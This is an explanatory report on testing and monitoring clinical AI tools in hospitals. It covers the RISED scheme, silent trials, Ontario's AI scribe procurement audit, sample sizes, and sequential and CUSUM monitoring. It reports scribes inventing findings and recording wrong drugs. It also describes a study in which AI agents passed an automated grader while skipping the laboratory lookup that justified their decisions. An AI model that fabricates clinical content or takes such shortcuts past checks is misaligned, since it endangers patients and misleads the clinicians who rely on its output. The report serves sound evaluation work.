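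The best-known failure that a local test could have caught is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, for which the company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Wong and others published an outside validation covering 38,455 hospital stays. According to *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC was 0.63, and the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays, or nearly 7,000. Many hospitals were already using the model, and any of them could have made the same comparison before switching on the alerts.

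The second version, which hospitals can tune to their own patients, did much better in the 2026 study, so a hospital shouldn't reject it because of the 2021 figures. But the right cut-off differed so much between health systems that a hospital shouldn't accept it because of the 2026 figures either.

Testing a tool on past cases has drawbacks. A patient's full record includes laboratory results that arrived hours after the tool would have had to produce its score, so testers must give the tool only what was in the record at that moment. For AI scribes there may be no past cases, because few hospitals keep recordings of visits. Testers then have to use simulated consultations or ask patients for permission to record.

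### Pass, fail or inconclusive

RISED is a published scheme for turning test results into a decision. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed it for risk scores and similar models, and named it after the five properties it covers:

| Property | What the scheme measures | Main default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of patients whose flag changes when the same facts are coded differently | Under 5% |
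| Inclusivity | Gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients whose flag changes when the cut-off moves | At most 10% |
| Equity | Correlation between scores and a separate measure of clinical need | At least 0.70 |
| Deployability | Time taken to score the whole set of patients | At most half a second |

("Sensitivity" here does not have its usual meaning, the share of cases that a tool catches.)

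For the statistical tests, the verdict depends on the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The model passes if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold and fails if it is all on the other side. If the interval includes the threshold, the verdict is inconclusive and the testers need more cases. Suppose a hospital measures an AUROC gap of 0.04 between men and women, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.09, and the threshold is 0.05. The verdict is inconclusive because the true gap could easily be above the threshold, even though the estimate is below it. A poor result on equity, unlike one on the other four properties, doesn't block the model but prompts a search for a better measure of need.

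Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the scheme on several public datasets. On 99,492 records of hospital patients with diabetes, the model passed on reliability but clearly failed on the AUROC gap between groups, which was 0.262. On data from 4,096 people in a US health survey, the scheme's verdicts were inconclusive.

An inconclusive verdict has to block the next step. Otherwise vendors would have an incentive to offer very small tests, which can rarely produce a clear fail. If one of 100 drafts from the example hospital's scribe fails, the interval for the failure rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. This includes the stop limit of 2%, so the hospital would have to keep testing. The length of that further testing is calculated in the next section.

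Bellibatlu and colleagues call the default thresholds "starting values" and tell users to adjust them for their own purpose, and some do need adjusting. The sensitivity test moves the cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9, much further than a hospital is likely to move it, so a useful model could fail for a reason that would never matter in practice. The scheme also has no threshold for overall accuracy, so a model that ranked patients no better than chance would pass the test of AUROC gaps if it were equally bad for everyone. A hospital that uses RISED still has to add its own limits for missed cases and false alarms.

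### Silent mode on live cases

In silent mode, the tool runs on live cases but the clinicians treating those patients don't see its output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show why a good result on past cases is not enough. At a children's hospital in Toronto, they had built a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. On past cases its AUROC was 0.90. When they ran it silently on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

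The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, so the researchers first added age and side to the model. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause of the poor performance was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the two still differed after the same processing. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. They needed the second trial because they had used the first one's cases to find the fault and retrain the model, so those cases could no longer serve as an independent test.

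During the first trial, the model flagged every kidney as blocked. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, and a hospital that limited only missed cases would have passed it. For the second trial, Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for girls, but only six of the blocked kidneys belonged to girls. Six out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, so the result for girls is inconclusive.

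Silent mode also gives reviewers a cleaner reference standard than they will have once clinicians can see the tool's output. Hidden alerts cannot influence the diagnoses that doctors record. They also cannot prompt early treatment that prevents sepsis and makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. With a scribe, the clinician writes the usual note while the scribe drafts a hidden one from a recording of the visit. The hospital can then grade both notes, which gives it a human baseline for the same patients.

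Before a silent trial starts, the hospital has to decide what to do if the tool's hidden output seems to show a danger that the treating doctor has missed. Someone outside the treating team should review such cases quickly. The hospital should record how often this reviewer alerts the doctor, because each alert lets the tool's output influence care, which a silent trial is meant to avoid.

Silent mode can't show what clinicians will do with the output. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for measuring how a model behaves, but treats the effect on patients as a separate question that needs a prospective study, ideally a randomised trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how researchers ran them and what they measured.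 If a vendor mentions a successful silent trial, a buyer should ask how many cases it included, what limit the tool had to meet and who set that limit.

Some tools should be refused before they reach this stage. When Kadoury and colleagues audited the models on their platform, they found heart ultrasound tools with missing components and a model labelled with the wrong type of scan. None of the affected models had reached clinicians, and each must now have its defects fixed and pass a silent evaluation before clinicians can use it.

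### Limited launch and full use

In a limited launch, a few clinicians use the tool on real patients for a fixed period. The example hospital can now measure for the first time the share of serious errors that clinicians correct, by comparing saved drafts with signed notes. If the share is lower than the hospital assumed, it should lower the stop limit before any other clinic gets the scribe. It also helps to set an end date on which the hospital switches the tool off unless the named person responsible has signed a decision to continue. Otherwise, a pilot can turn into full use without anyone deciding it should.

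Hospitals often judge pilots by how much work they save. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that Duke is introducing an AI voice agent for callers at its eight cancer sites in North Carolina. During the pilot, the proportion of callers who went straight to a triage nurse fell by almost two-thirds, but this figure doesn't show whether any of the diverted callers urgently needed a nurse. A safety limit for such a tool would have to cap the share of urgent calls that reached a nurse late or not at all.

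Clinicians' opinions cannot replace checking outputs either. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 78.1% of 638 ratings of AI reports were positive, but clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged and disputed cases, so the ratings do not measure accuracy.

A limited launch is too small to reveal rare errors. If one clinic produces 1,000 notes during the pilot, an error that occurs once in 10,000 notes has about a 10% chance of appearing. In full use, at 2,000 notes a week, it would appear about every five weeks. The hospital therefore needs to keep checking after the last step, and to have the old way of working available in case it has to suspend the tool. After a major update, the tool should go back to silent mode. Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals, which a later section covers, also proceeds in stages.

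### Ontario's scribe procurement

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes before approving them, found serious errors and approved them anyway. The Auditor General of Ontario described this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report dated May 12. The auditors examined the agency's procurement records but did not test any scribes themselves. The agency had set up its list of approved vendors in April 2025.

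Vendors first had to declare that their scribes met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then sent each vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own systems and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. No one observed these runs, so a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. Medical professionals from two other provincial bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, judged the notes.

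All 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved had made errors of at least one type:

| Error | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral or blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health, in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health, in both tests | 6 of 20 |

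One invented statement was "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A later doctor could decide not to examine the patient because of it.

These are counts of vendors, not error rates. The test could expose a bad scribe, but two notes each were too few to establish that a scribe was good. A scribe that made a serious error in half of its notes would still have a one in four chance of producing two notes without one.

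The errors had little effect on the outcome because of the way Supply Ontario added up the points:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average, approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
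| Business, such as pricing and training | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points, or 70% of the total, to pass, and there was no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor whose notes scored zero for accuracy could still have earned the other 510 points, or 96% of the total. One that scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could have earned 407 points and still passed. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could have passed only with full marks on everything else. The accuracy test could change the result only for a vendor whose other scores left it no more than 20 points short of passing.

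Giving accuracy more weight would not have solved this. If it had counted for 25% of the total, a vendor that scored zero on accuracy could still have scored 75 out of 100 and passed. In any total, points for one criterion can make up for failure on another, but having a local office does not protect a patient whose record names the wrong drug. A minimum score on each safety criterion prevents this. If Supply Ontario had required 15 points out of 20 for accuracy, a vendor with the average score of 12 would have failed, whatever its other scores. Rejecting every vendor whose tool recorded a wrong drug would have excluded 12 of the 20 vendors. Supply Ontario could have applied either rule and still preferred local companies among those that passed.

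The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements, though its reply mentions security and privacy but not accuracy. It refused to increase the weights, arguing that they were appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements of the first stage. But vendors met those requirements by declaring that they did. For example, 11 of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted an outside security report or certificate. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use scribes argue that this reliance on vendors' unverified statements was a more significant finding than the invented content.

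### Old tools and doctors' checks

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, responded to the audit by saying that Ontario's evaluation was several years old and that better systems had since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). "Several years" seems too long, since the list of approved scribes took effect 13 months before the audit report. But scribes do improve quickly, and the error counts probably overstate how often current versions fail. If the products have changed that much, the approvals are also out of date. None of the Auditor General's recommendations asked Supply Ontario to retest the 20 approved scribes or remove any from the list.

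The other reply was that doctors check the notes. In a news story carried by Boolokam, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that the errors came from the testing phase and that doctors "oversee every aspect" of the product's use. He is right that a test should find errors, but it should also affect which products get approved, and this one barely could. OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review their notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to examine whether future contracts can require this. A confirmation button would create a record, although a busy doctor could click it without reading the note.

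The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considered the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as there was disciplined procurement and human review. That is reasonable, but the audit had found weaknesses in both.

Even a strict test would have had limited effect, because health-care providers in Ontario may buy scribes that are not on the approved list. A rejected vendor would have lost an advantage in the market, but only the clinics themselves could have kept its product away from patients.

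### A refusal in Nebraska

Bruce (2026), in *The pilot we killed*, reports that Nebraska Medicine, a health system based in Omaha, abandoned an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy levelled off near 80%. A cancer registry is a database of diagnoses, treatments and outcomes, which trained staff usually compile from patients' charts. If about one answer in five is wrong and nobody knows which, staff have to check them all, and much of the expected saving disappears.

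Approved scribes in Ontario averaged 12 out of 20 points (60%) for accuracy. This is a panel's score for two notes, not a share of correct answers, so it doesn't mean Nebraska rejected a better tool than Ontario accepted. Low accuracy was enough to end the project in Nebraska, while a vendor in Ontario could make up for it with points on other criteria.

The health system was generally willing to use AI. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy*, Michael Hasselberg, its chief transformation and digital officer, was enthusiastic about using generative AI to develop tools in-house. Refusing this tool was also easier than refusing many others would be, because a registry can keep working as before and no patient's treatment that day depends on it.

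Few hospitals publicise decisions like this one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI tools after their development, found many recommendations on how to withdraw a model but little direct evidence of how organisations do it.

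## How many outputs to check, and when the results require a stop

The hospital whose scribe drafts 2,000 notes a week has a stop limit of 2%, but the limit only works if someone checks enough drafts to tell whether the scribe exceeds it. Suppose a senior doctor reads 20 drafts a month. If 2% of all drafts contain a serious error, the chance that her 20 include at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. In about two months out of three, she would find no serious errors, even though the hospital should suspend the scribe.

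According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, most monitoring of radiology AI still relies on manual reviews of small amounts of data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools.

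### What a clean sample can rule out

If a share p of a tool's outputs contain a serious error, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, a hospital needs that chance to be 5% or less, so it needs a clean sample of at least

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is roughly 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that nobody in their trials had.

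| Serious-error rate to rule out | Outputs to check, with no serious error among them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, 20 drafts without an error rule out only error rates above 14%. If the sample contains one error, the hospital would need 236 drafts instead of 149 to rule out a rate of 2%.

These numbers hardly depend on how many notes the tool writes. A hospital with 2,000 notes a week and one with 20,000 both need 149 notes without a serious error. The formula assumes that reviewers choose outputs at random and catch every serious error. If they miss a quarter of those errors, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.5%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so 149 notes from three doctors in one clinic provide less evidence than 149 from across the hospital.

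### Random, stratified and risk-directed samples

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection, which can be hard to arrange. In the University of California, Davis scribe pilot, the project team asked 31 physicians to assess 20 of their own notes each. Despite repeated reminders, the median physician assessed 11, and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes the uneven response as a possible source of bias. A doctor who skips the form on a busy day may be leaving out the notes most likely to contain errors, so it is safer for software to pick the notes.

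In a stratified sample, reviewers group the outputs, for example by clinic or language, and draw at random from each group. This guarantees some outputs from every group. It also makes the overall estimate more precise if error rates differ a lot between groups.

A risk-directed sample concentrates on the outputs most likely to be wrong, such as notes from long visits with many medicines. It finds more errors per hour of work, but the share of errors in it isn't the tool's error rate. Suppose that 200 of the week's 2,000 notes are high-risk, and reviewers check 100 of those and 100 of the other 1,800:

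| | Notes written | Notes checked | Serious errors found | Notes that each checked note represents | Estimated errors in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 200 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 1,800 | 100 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 7 | | 30 |

The raw error rate is 7 in 200 notes, or 3.5%, which is above the stop limit. Weighting each note by the number of notes it represents gives the correct estimate of 30 in 2,000, or 1.5%, which is below the limit. The hospital can only do this if it recorded how likely each note was to be selected. The weighted estimate also depends heavily on one error among the ordinary notes, without which it would have been 0.6%.

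Weighting can still save a lot of work. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared the designs on six datasets. For one, from a proprietary model with an error rate of 0.44%, they simulated 500 checks. Stratifying made the estimate 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, weighting by risk 4.2 times, and doing both 6.3 times, so 500 checks chosen using both methods were as informative as about 3,200 random ones. But on a small breast cancer dataset, weighting by risk alone did slightly worse than random sampling, because the risk score was a poor guide to where the errors were. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which covers very rare errors, recommends mixing random cases into a risk-directed sample so that no single case gets an enormous weight.

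For most hospitals, the simplest arrangement is to keep two samples. Reviewers use a random sample to determine whether the tool has exceeded an error limit, and a smaller risk-directed sample to look for dangerous errors. They should not count errors from the second sample toward the limit, but any error that requires a stop after a single occurrence does so in either sample.

### Checking what the tool did not flag

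Checking only the cases a diagnostic tool flags, which clinicians will be looking at anyway, can reveal false alarms but never a missed case. Suppose an image reader flags 100 of 1,000 scans, and 40 of those patients turn out to have cancer. If nobody checks the other 900, the tool appears to have caught every cancer. If reviewers check a random 90 of them and find one cancer, it represents about ten among the 900, so the tool caught an estimated 40 of 50 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate would be 67% if they found two cancers and 100% if they found none.

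Statisticians call this inflation verification bias. As the example shows, a correction that depends on one or two missed cases is unstable, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reaches the same conclusion from simulations. Reviewers can address this by checking more of the unflagged cases.

Outputs that have passed an automated check need sampling too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026) examined 587 runs of AI agents on clinical tasks, all of which an automated grader had accepted. A second program, which checked the individual steps, flagged nine of them (1.5%). In each, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision, a shortcut that could have been dangerous with another patient.

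### Directing review by evidence sufficiency

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much work directed review might save and how badly it can fail in an unfamiliar setting. The study used a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. In most of the experiments, the model questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers then hid the diagnosis and the reasoning, and had the same model rate whether the evidence it had collected was sufficient for any diagnosis. They automatically accepted the highest-scoring half of cases and assigned the rest to clinicians.

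| Test cases | Number | Correct, all cases | Correct, accepted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions | 551 | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Four causes of acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Two types of liver cancer, one hospital | 181 | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Mixed cases from nine specialty groups | 274 | 48.2% | 55.5% |

The method sent 97% of the wrong diagnoses to clinicians for the common acute conditions, but almost half of the diagnoses it accepted for the mixed cases were wrong. Using a much stronger model to make the diagnoses raised accuracy in the accepted half to only 86%. The liver result was also less impressive than it looks, because every accepted case was the more common of the two cancers, and accuracy in the accepted half fell to 85% when the researchers removed the imaging reports.

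The score measures whether there is enough evidence, not whether the model has read it correctly. One patient with an inflamed gallbladder had a high score because the ultrasound findings were all there, but the model diagnosed a milder condition. The model gave the correct diagnosis in four repeat runs.

Qiu and colleagues therefore require a local test before a hospital accepts any case automatically. They take up to 300 local cases and calculate a lower confidence limit for accuracy in the accepted half. If the limit is at least 95%, automatic acceptance can begin. If not, they run each case five times and test the consensus diagnosis. If that also fails, clinicians review every case. They simulated this procedure 200 times for each set of cases. For abdominal pain, the test wrongly approved automatic acceptance in 3.5% of simulations. It never did so for the mixed cases, even with a 90%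 requirement.

A target of 95% still allows one accepted diagnosis in 20 to be wrong. When the researchers raised the target to 98%, more than 85% of simulations on the two acute sets ended with clinicians reviewing everything. This happened because, by the rule of three, 150 cases (half of 300) with no errors are barely enough to rule out an error rate of 2%, so a single wrong diagnosis fails the test.

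The study used retrospective cases, and one of its two lead authors works for Mindray, a medical device company. "Cost-effective" in the title refers to computing, and the researchers did not measure clinicians' time. They say a hospital would have to keep monitoring errors among accepted cases. This requires checking a random sample of those cases, which takes up some of the time saved.

### Groups of patients and rare errors

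A hospital needs the largest samples when it wants assurance about each group of patients, or about errors that are rare but severe. If 5% of visits involve an interpreter, a random sample of 300 notes will include about 15 from those visits. Even if all 15 are error-free, the hospital can rule out only error rates above 18% for interpreted visits. To rule out error rates above 2%, it needs 149 error-free notes from those visits, and doing the same for ten groups takes 1,490.

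Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If the hospital tests ten groups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. It makes sense to choose in advance two or three groups for which there is a specific reason to expect trouble, such as people whose accents an AI scribe struggles with.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 notes with no such error, and even at that rate the scribe would produce two a week. A hospital has to look for these errors directly, with risk-directed samples and the methods in the section on failures that sampled reviews miss.

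### A sequential test for the scribe

A fixed sample wastes effort when the answer is obvious early. A sequential test is a statistical test that reviewers update after each case, so they can end the test early whether the tool is passing or failing. For the scribe, reviewers use it to judge whether the results better fit the acceptable serious-error rate of 0.5% or the stop limit of 2%.

The hospital first chooses how often it is willing to be wrong. The false-stop risk is the chance of stopping a scribe whose true rate is 0.5%, and here it is 5%. The missed-stop risk is the chance of passing a scribe whose true rate is 2%, and here it is 10%. Four numbers follow:

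- A draft with a serious error adds ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005) = 1.386 to the score, because such a draft is four times as likely at a rate of 2% as at 0.5%.
- A clean draft subtracts 0.0152, because ln(0.98 ÷ 0.995) = −0.0152.
- The hospital stops the scribe if the score reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) = 2.89.
- The scribe passes if the score falls to ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) = −2.25.

The score starts at zero. At 2.89, the results so far are 18 times as likely under a rate of 2% as under 0.5%. Reviewers don't need to do the arithmetic, because they can use a table:

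| Serious errors so far | Stop if the latest one came at or before draft | Pass on reaching draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 149 |
| 1 | – | 241 |
| 2 | – | 333 |
| 3 | 86 | 425 |
| 4 | 178 | 518 |
| 5 | 271 | 610 |

Three errors in the first 86 drafts stop the scribe. Two are never enough, because they add only 2.77. With no errors, the scribe passes after 149 drafts. Reviewers can also use the table to resolve the inconclusive acceptance test in the previous section, in which one of 100 drafts failed. If the next 141 drafts have no errors, the scribe passes at draft 241.

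On average, the test needs about 250 drafts if the true rate is 0.5% and about 220 if it is 2%. A fixed sample with the same two risks would need about 460. The test needs the most drafts when the true rate is between those two values. At 1%, it needs about 360 on average and stops the scribe roughly one time in three.

The test stops a scribe much sooner when serious errors are common. The UC Davis physicians found errors with potential for serious harm in 19 of 356 notes, or 5.3%. At that rate, the test would typically stop a scribe after about 60 drafts. This doesn't mean that every hospital should reject the scribe they reviewed, because the physicians judged a 2024 product on their own scale of severity.

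Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, applied a test of this kind to records of 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. They used the same 5% and 10% risks, set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and adjusted for how ill each patient was. The state's own analysis had identified unusually high mortality five times, in two hospitals. The sequential test detected all five and raised one false alarm. The study was retrospective, but the state's reports had been slow. One hospital temporarily suspended its heart surgery programme after several bad years, and the public first learned of the problem at least two years after the operations.

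The 5% and 10% risks are conventions, and a hospital can choose differently. A false stop means that doctors type their own notes for a while. A missed stop puts about 20 uncorrected serious errors into patients' records every week, by the estimate used earlier. A hospital that considers a missed stop worse could swap the two risks. Two serious errors in the first 36 drafts would then stop the scribe, and it would need 191 clean drafts to pass.

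### Why repeated looks at an ordinary test go wrong

Many hospitals would do something simpler, such as running a standard significance test on the accumulated results every month and acting if the result is significant at the 5% level. The 5% applies to a single test. Each further look is another opportunity for chance to produce an alarm, and the risks add up. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculated by how much, for a trial comparing two treatments that are in fact equally good:

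| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* points out that a false alarm is certain with unlimited looks at the data. The exact figures depend on the test. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) simulated a trial with 20 looks and found that uncorrected methods had a false-alarm risk of 13% to 15%, about three times the intended risk.

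Someone who wants to keep the tool can just as easily make the opposite mistake, by continuing to collect data after a bad month until the result is no longer significant.

The sequential test avoids both problems because its limits already allow for a look after every draft. Methods based on e-values, a newer measure of evidence, stay valid even with no schedule and no planned end. For the scribe, this would mean stopping when the results are 20 times as likely under 2% as under 0.5%, a score of 3.00 instead of 2.89. This flexibility makes a real difference harder to detect. In the simulated trial, the e-value method detected one 72% of the time, compared with 86% for a test with 20 planned looks.

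### Monitoring without an end date

The sequential test suits an acceptance test or a limited launch, which has to end in a decision. It is unsuitable for a tool in full use, because past good results can hide a new problem. If the scribe has an error rate of 0.5% over 1,000 checked drafts and the score keeps accumulating, the score will be around −8. If an update then raises the error rate to 2%, reviewers will have to check about 860 more drafts, on average, before the score reaches 2.89.

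A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by not letting the score fall below zero. Clean drafts still lower the score and errors still raise it, but the scribe can't build up credit to offset later errors. The tool also never passes for good, because the chart runs for as long as the tool is in use. The hospital resets the score to zero after each alarm and investigation.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used CUSUMs to track how often newborns at a hospital in Bristol, England, had a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition. The rate had been 0.44%, close to the acceptable rate for the scribe. They ran one chart for first-time mothers and another for the rest, using records from 2005. Each chart raised two alarms for that year, when 27 babies had low scores, ten more than expected. The charts were run only afterwards,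 so the alarms came too late to help anyone.

A CUSUM chart runs indefinitely, so it will eventually raise a false alarm, and the hospital has to decide how often it can tolerate one. With a limit of 1, the Bristol chart for first-time mothers would raise a false alarm every 1,730 births on average and take about 710 births to detect a 50% rise in the odds. With a limit of 1.5, it would raise a false alarm every 4,420 births on average and take about 1,300 to detect the same rise. Sibanda and Sibanda preferred the lower limit because the higher one could let the hospital slip back to its old rate unnoticed.

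The scribe's hospital can put two lines on one chart and use them for its warning limit and its stop limit. These averages are approximate:

| Score on the chart | Action | Drafts checked between false alarms, at a rate of 0.5% | Drafts checked before detection, at a rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.89 | Investigate and check more drafts | 3,300 | 200 |
| 4.5 | Suspend the scribe | 18,000 | 320 |

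At 100 checked drafts a week, the hospital would investigate a false alarm about every eight months and suspend a good scribe about once every three and a half years. If the rate rose to 2%, it would suspend the scribe in just over three weeks. At a steady rate of 1%, the chart would also cross the upper line, but only after about 1,500 drafts, or 15 weeks, which gives the hospital time to find the cause. If the hospital decides to accept 1%, it has to redesign the chart for that rate.

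### What checking costs, and what less checking costs

Estimates of the time needed to check one output vary with what the checker does:

- Reading an AI-written emergency note takes about 45 seconds, going by the estimate of 3.1 hours for 248 notes in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*.
- Editing a draft took clinicians 4.5 minutes on average in the simulations that *For the record* describes.
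- Grading an AI summary of a patient's records took physicians about ten minutes in a study that *Artificial Authority* describes.

The scribe's reviewers have to compare each draft with a recording, so ten minutes per draft is a reasonable guess, though it may be too low for long visits. At that rate, 149 drafts take about 25 hours, the average sequential test takes about 40, and 2,995 drafts take about 500. Having a second reviewer check every draft would double the hours.

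Checking less saves clinicians' time but delays the discovery of a problem. Suppose the scribe's serious-error rate jumps to 2%, so that 20 uncorrected faulty notes enter the record each week, and the hospital suspends the scribe when the CUSUM reaches 4.5:

| Drafts checked | Clinician hours a week | Average time until suspension | Faulty notes in the record by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a week | 17 | 3 weeks | 60 |
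| 50 a week | 8 | 6 weeks | 130 |
| 20 a week | 3 | 16 weeks | 320 |
| 20 a month | Under 1 | 16 months | 1,400 |

Cutting checks from 100 a week to 20 saves the hospital about 13 hours a week but lets through about 260 more faulty notes each time the scribe deteriorates. That may be a reasonable choice, but the people making it should see both numbers. The business case should also include the time spent checking. If the scribe saves two minutes a note, it saves 67 hours a week, and checking 100 drafts takes up 17 of them.

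An AI judge, meaning a language model that grades the tool's outputs, can reduce the hours. The study in *Artificial Authority* put its time at 22 seconds per summary. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews a hospital still needs if the judge grades everything and humans grade a random part. Let n* be the number of human reviews needed without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge grades, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. The number of human reviews is then

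n = N(1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.7, n is 65. However many outputs the judge grades, n never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. With an R² of 0.1, the judge barely reduces n. The hospital has to use a pilot to estimate R² for the errors that matter. A judge may agree with clinicians about a note's organisation and still overlook a missing allergy, in which case a high R² for overall quality is little evidence that the judge catches serious errors.

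### Small hospitals and pooling

One objection is that only large hospitals can do this. A clinic that checks ten notes a week would need 15 weeks to check 149 notes and about half a year to complete a sequential test of average length. Money and expertise are also short. Lu and colleagues (2022) report that an audit of reliability and fairness took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. According to an article carried by Scientific American, the audit covered just two models at Stanford, which has far more specialists than most hospitals.

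A small sample can provide enough evidence to stop a bad tool, even though it can't show that a good one is acceptable. Three serious errors in the clinic's first 20 notes would raise the score to 3.9, well past the stop limit, but 20 clean notes would not justify a pass. Even checking every note may not provide enough evidence. If the clinic writes only 60 notes in a month and all are clean, it knows that month's notes were sound, but the results are still consistent with a future error rate of almost 5%.

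The better solution is for hospitals to pool their results. If ten hospitals each check 15 drafts a week and find no serious errors, their combined 150 drafts are enough to rule out a serious error rate of 2% within a week. The hospitals need to use the same version of the tool, with the same settings, and the same definition of a serious error. Massachusetts did something similar for heart surgery. State rules required every hospital with a heart surgery programme to submit its results on a standard form, and a central team reviewed every case with a bad outcome and a sample of the others.

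Pooling results can hide a high error rate at one hospital. If nine hospitals have an error rate of 0.5% and the tenth has 5%, the pooled rate is 0.95%, well below the stop limit. Such differences between hospitals are common, as the range of results for Epic's sepsis model showed. Each hospital needs its own chart as well as the shared one. The shared chart will detect a fault in the tool itself, such as a bad update, within weeks. The local chart is slower, but it doesn't take many notes to detect a rate as high as 5%. At 15 drafts a week, the tenth hospital's chart would probably reach the stop line in about six weeks.

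## Who checks the outputs, and how independent they are

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that reviewers notice every serious error and report it. In practice reviewers miss errors, and some have reasons to keep quiet about the ones they find. They need to be independent of four things:

| Independent of | How the review fails otherwise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's money | The people counting errors gain if the tool looks good | The hospital pays the reviewers and chooses the sample |
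| The manager whose project is under review | Reviewers soften their findings, or the manager does it for them | Reviewers report to an office with no stake in the project |
| The tool's output | Reviewers accept what the tool wrote because they read it first | Reviewers record their own answer before they see the tool's |
| Other reviewers | The second reviewer copies the first, or both miss the same errors | Reviewers grade separately and come from different backgrounds |

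### The vendor's money and the manager's project

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lists several evaluations that scribe vendors have published of their own products. In one, the vendor's team found invented content in 31% of its scribe's notes, compared with 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. None of these vendors published the full method behind its count, so a buyer cannot repeat it. Fox works for Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI and so benefits if buyers worry about errors. But Fox's team released its instructions, settings and findings, so anyone can rerun its count.

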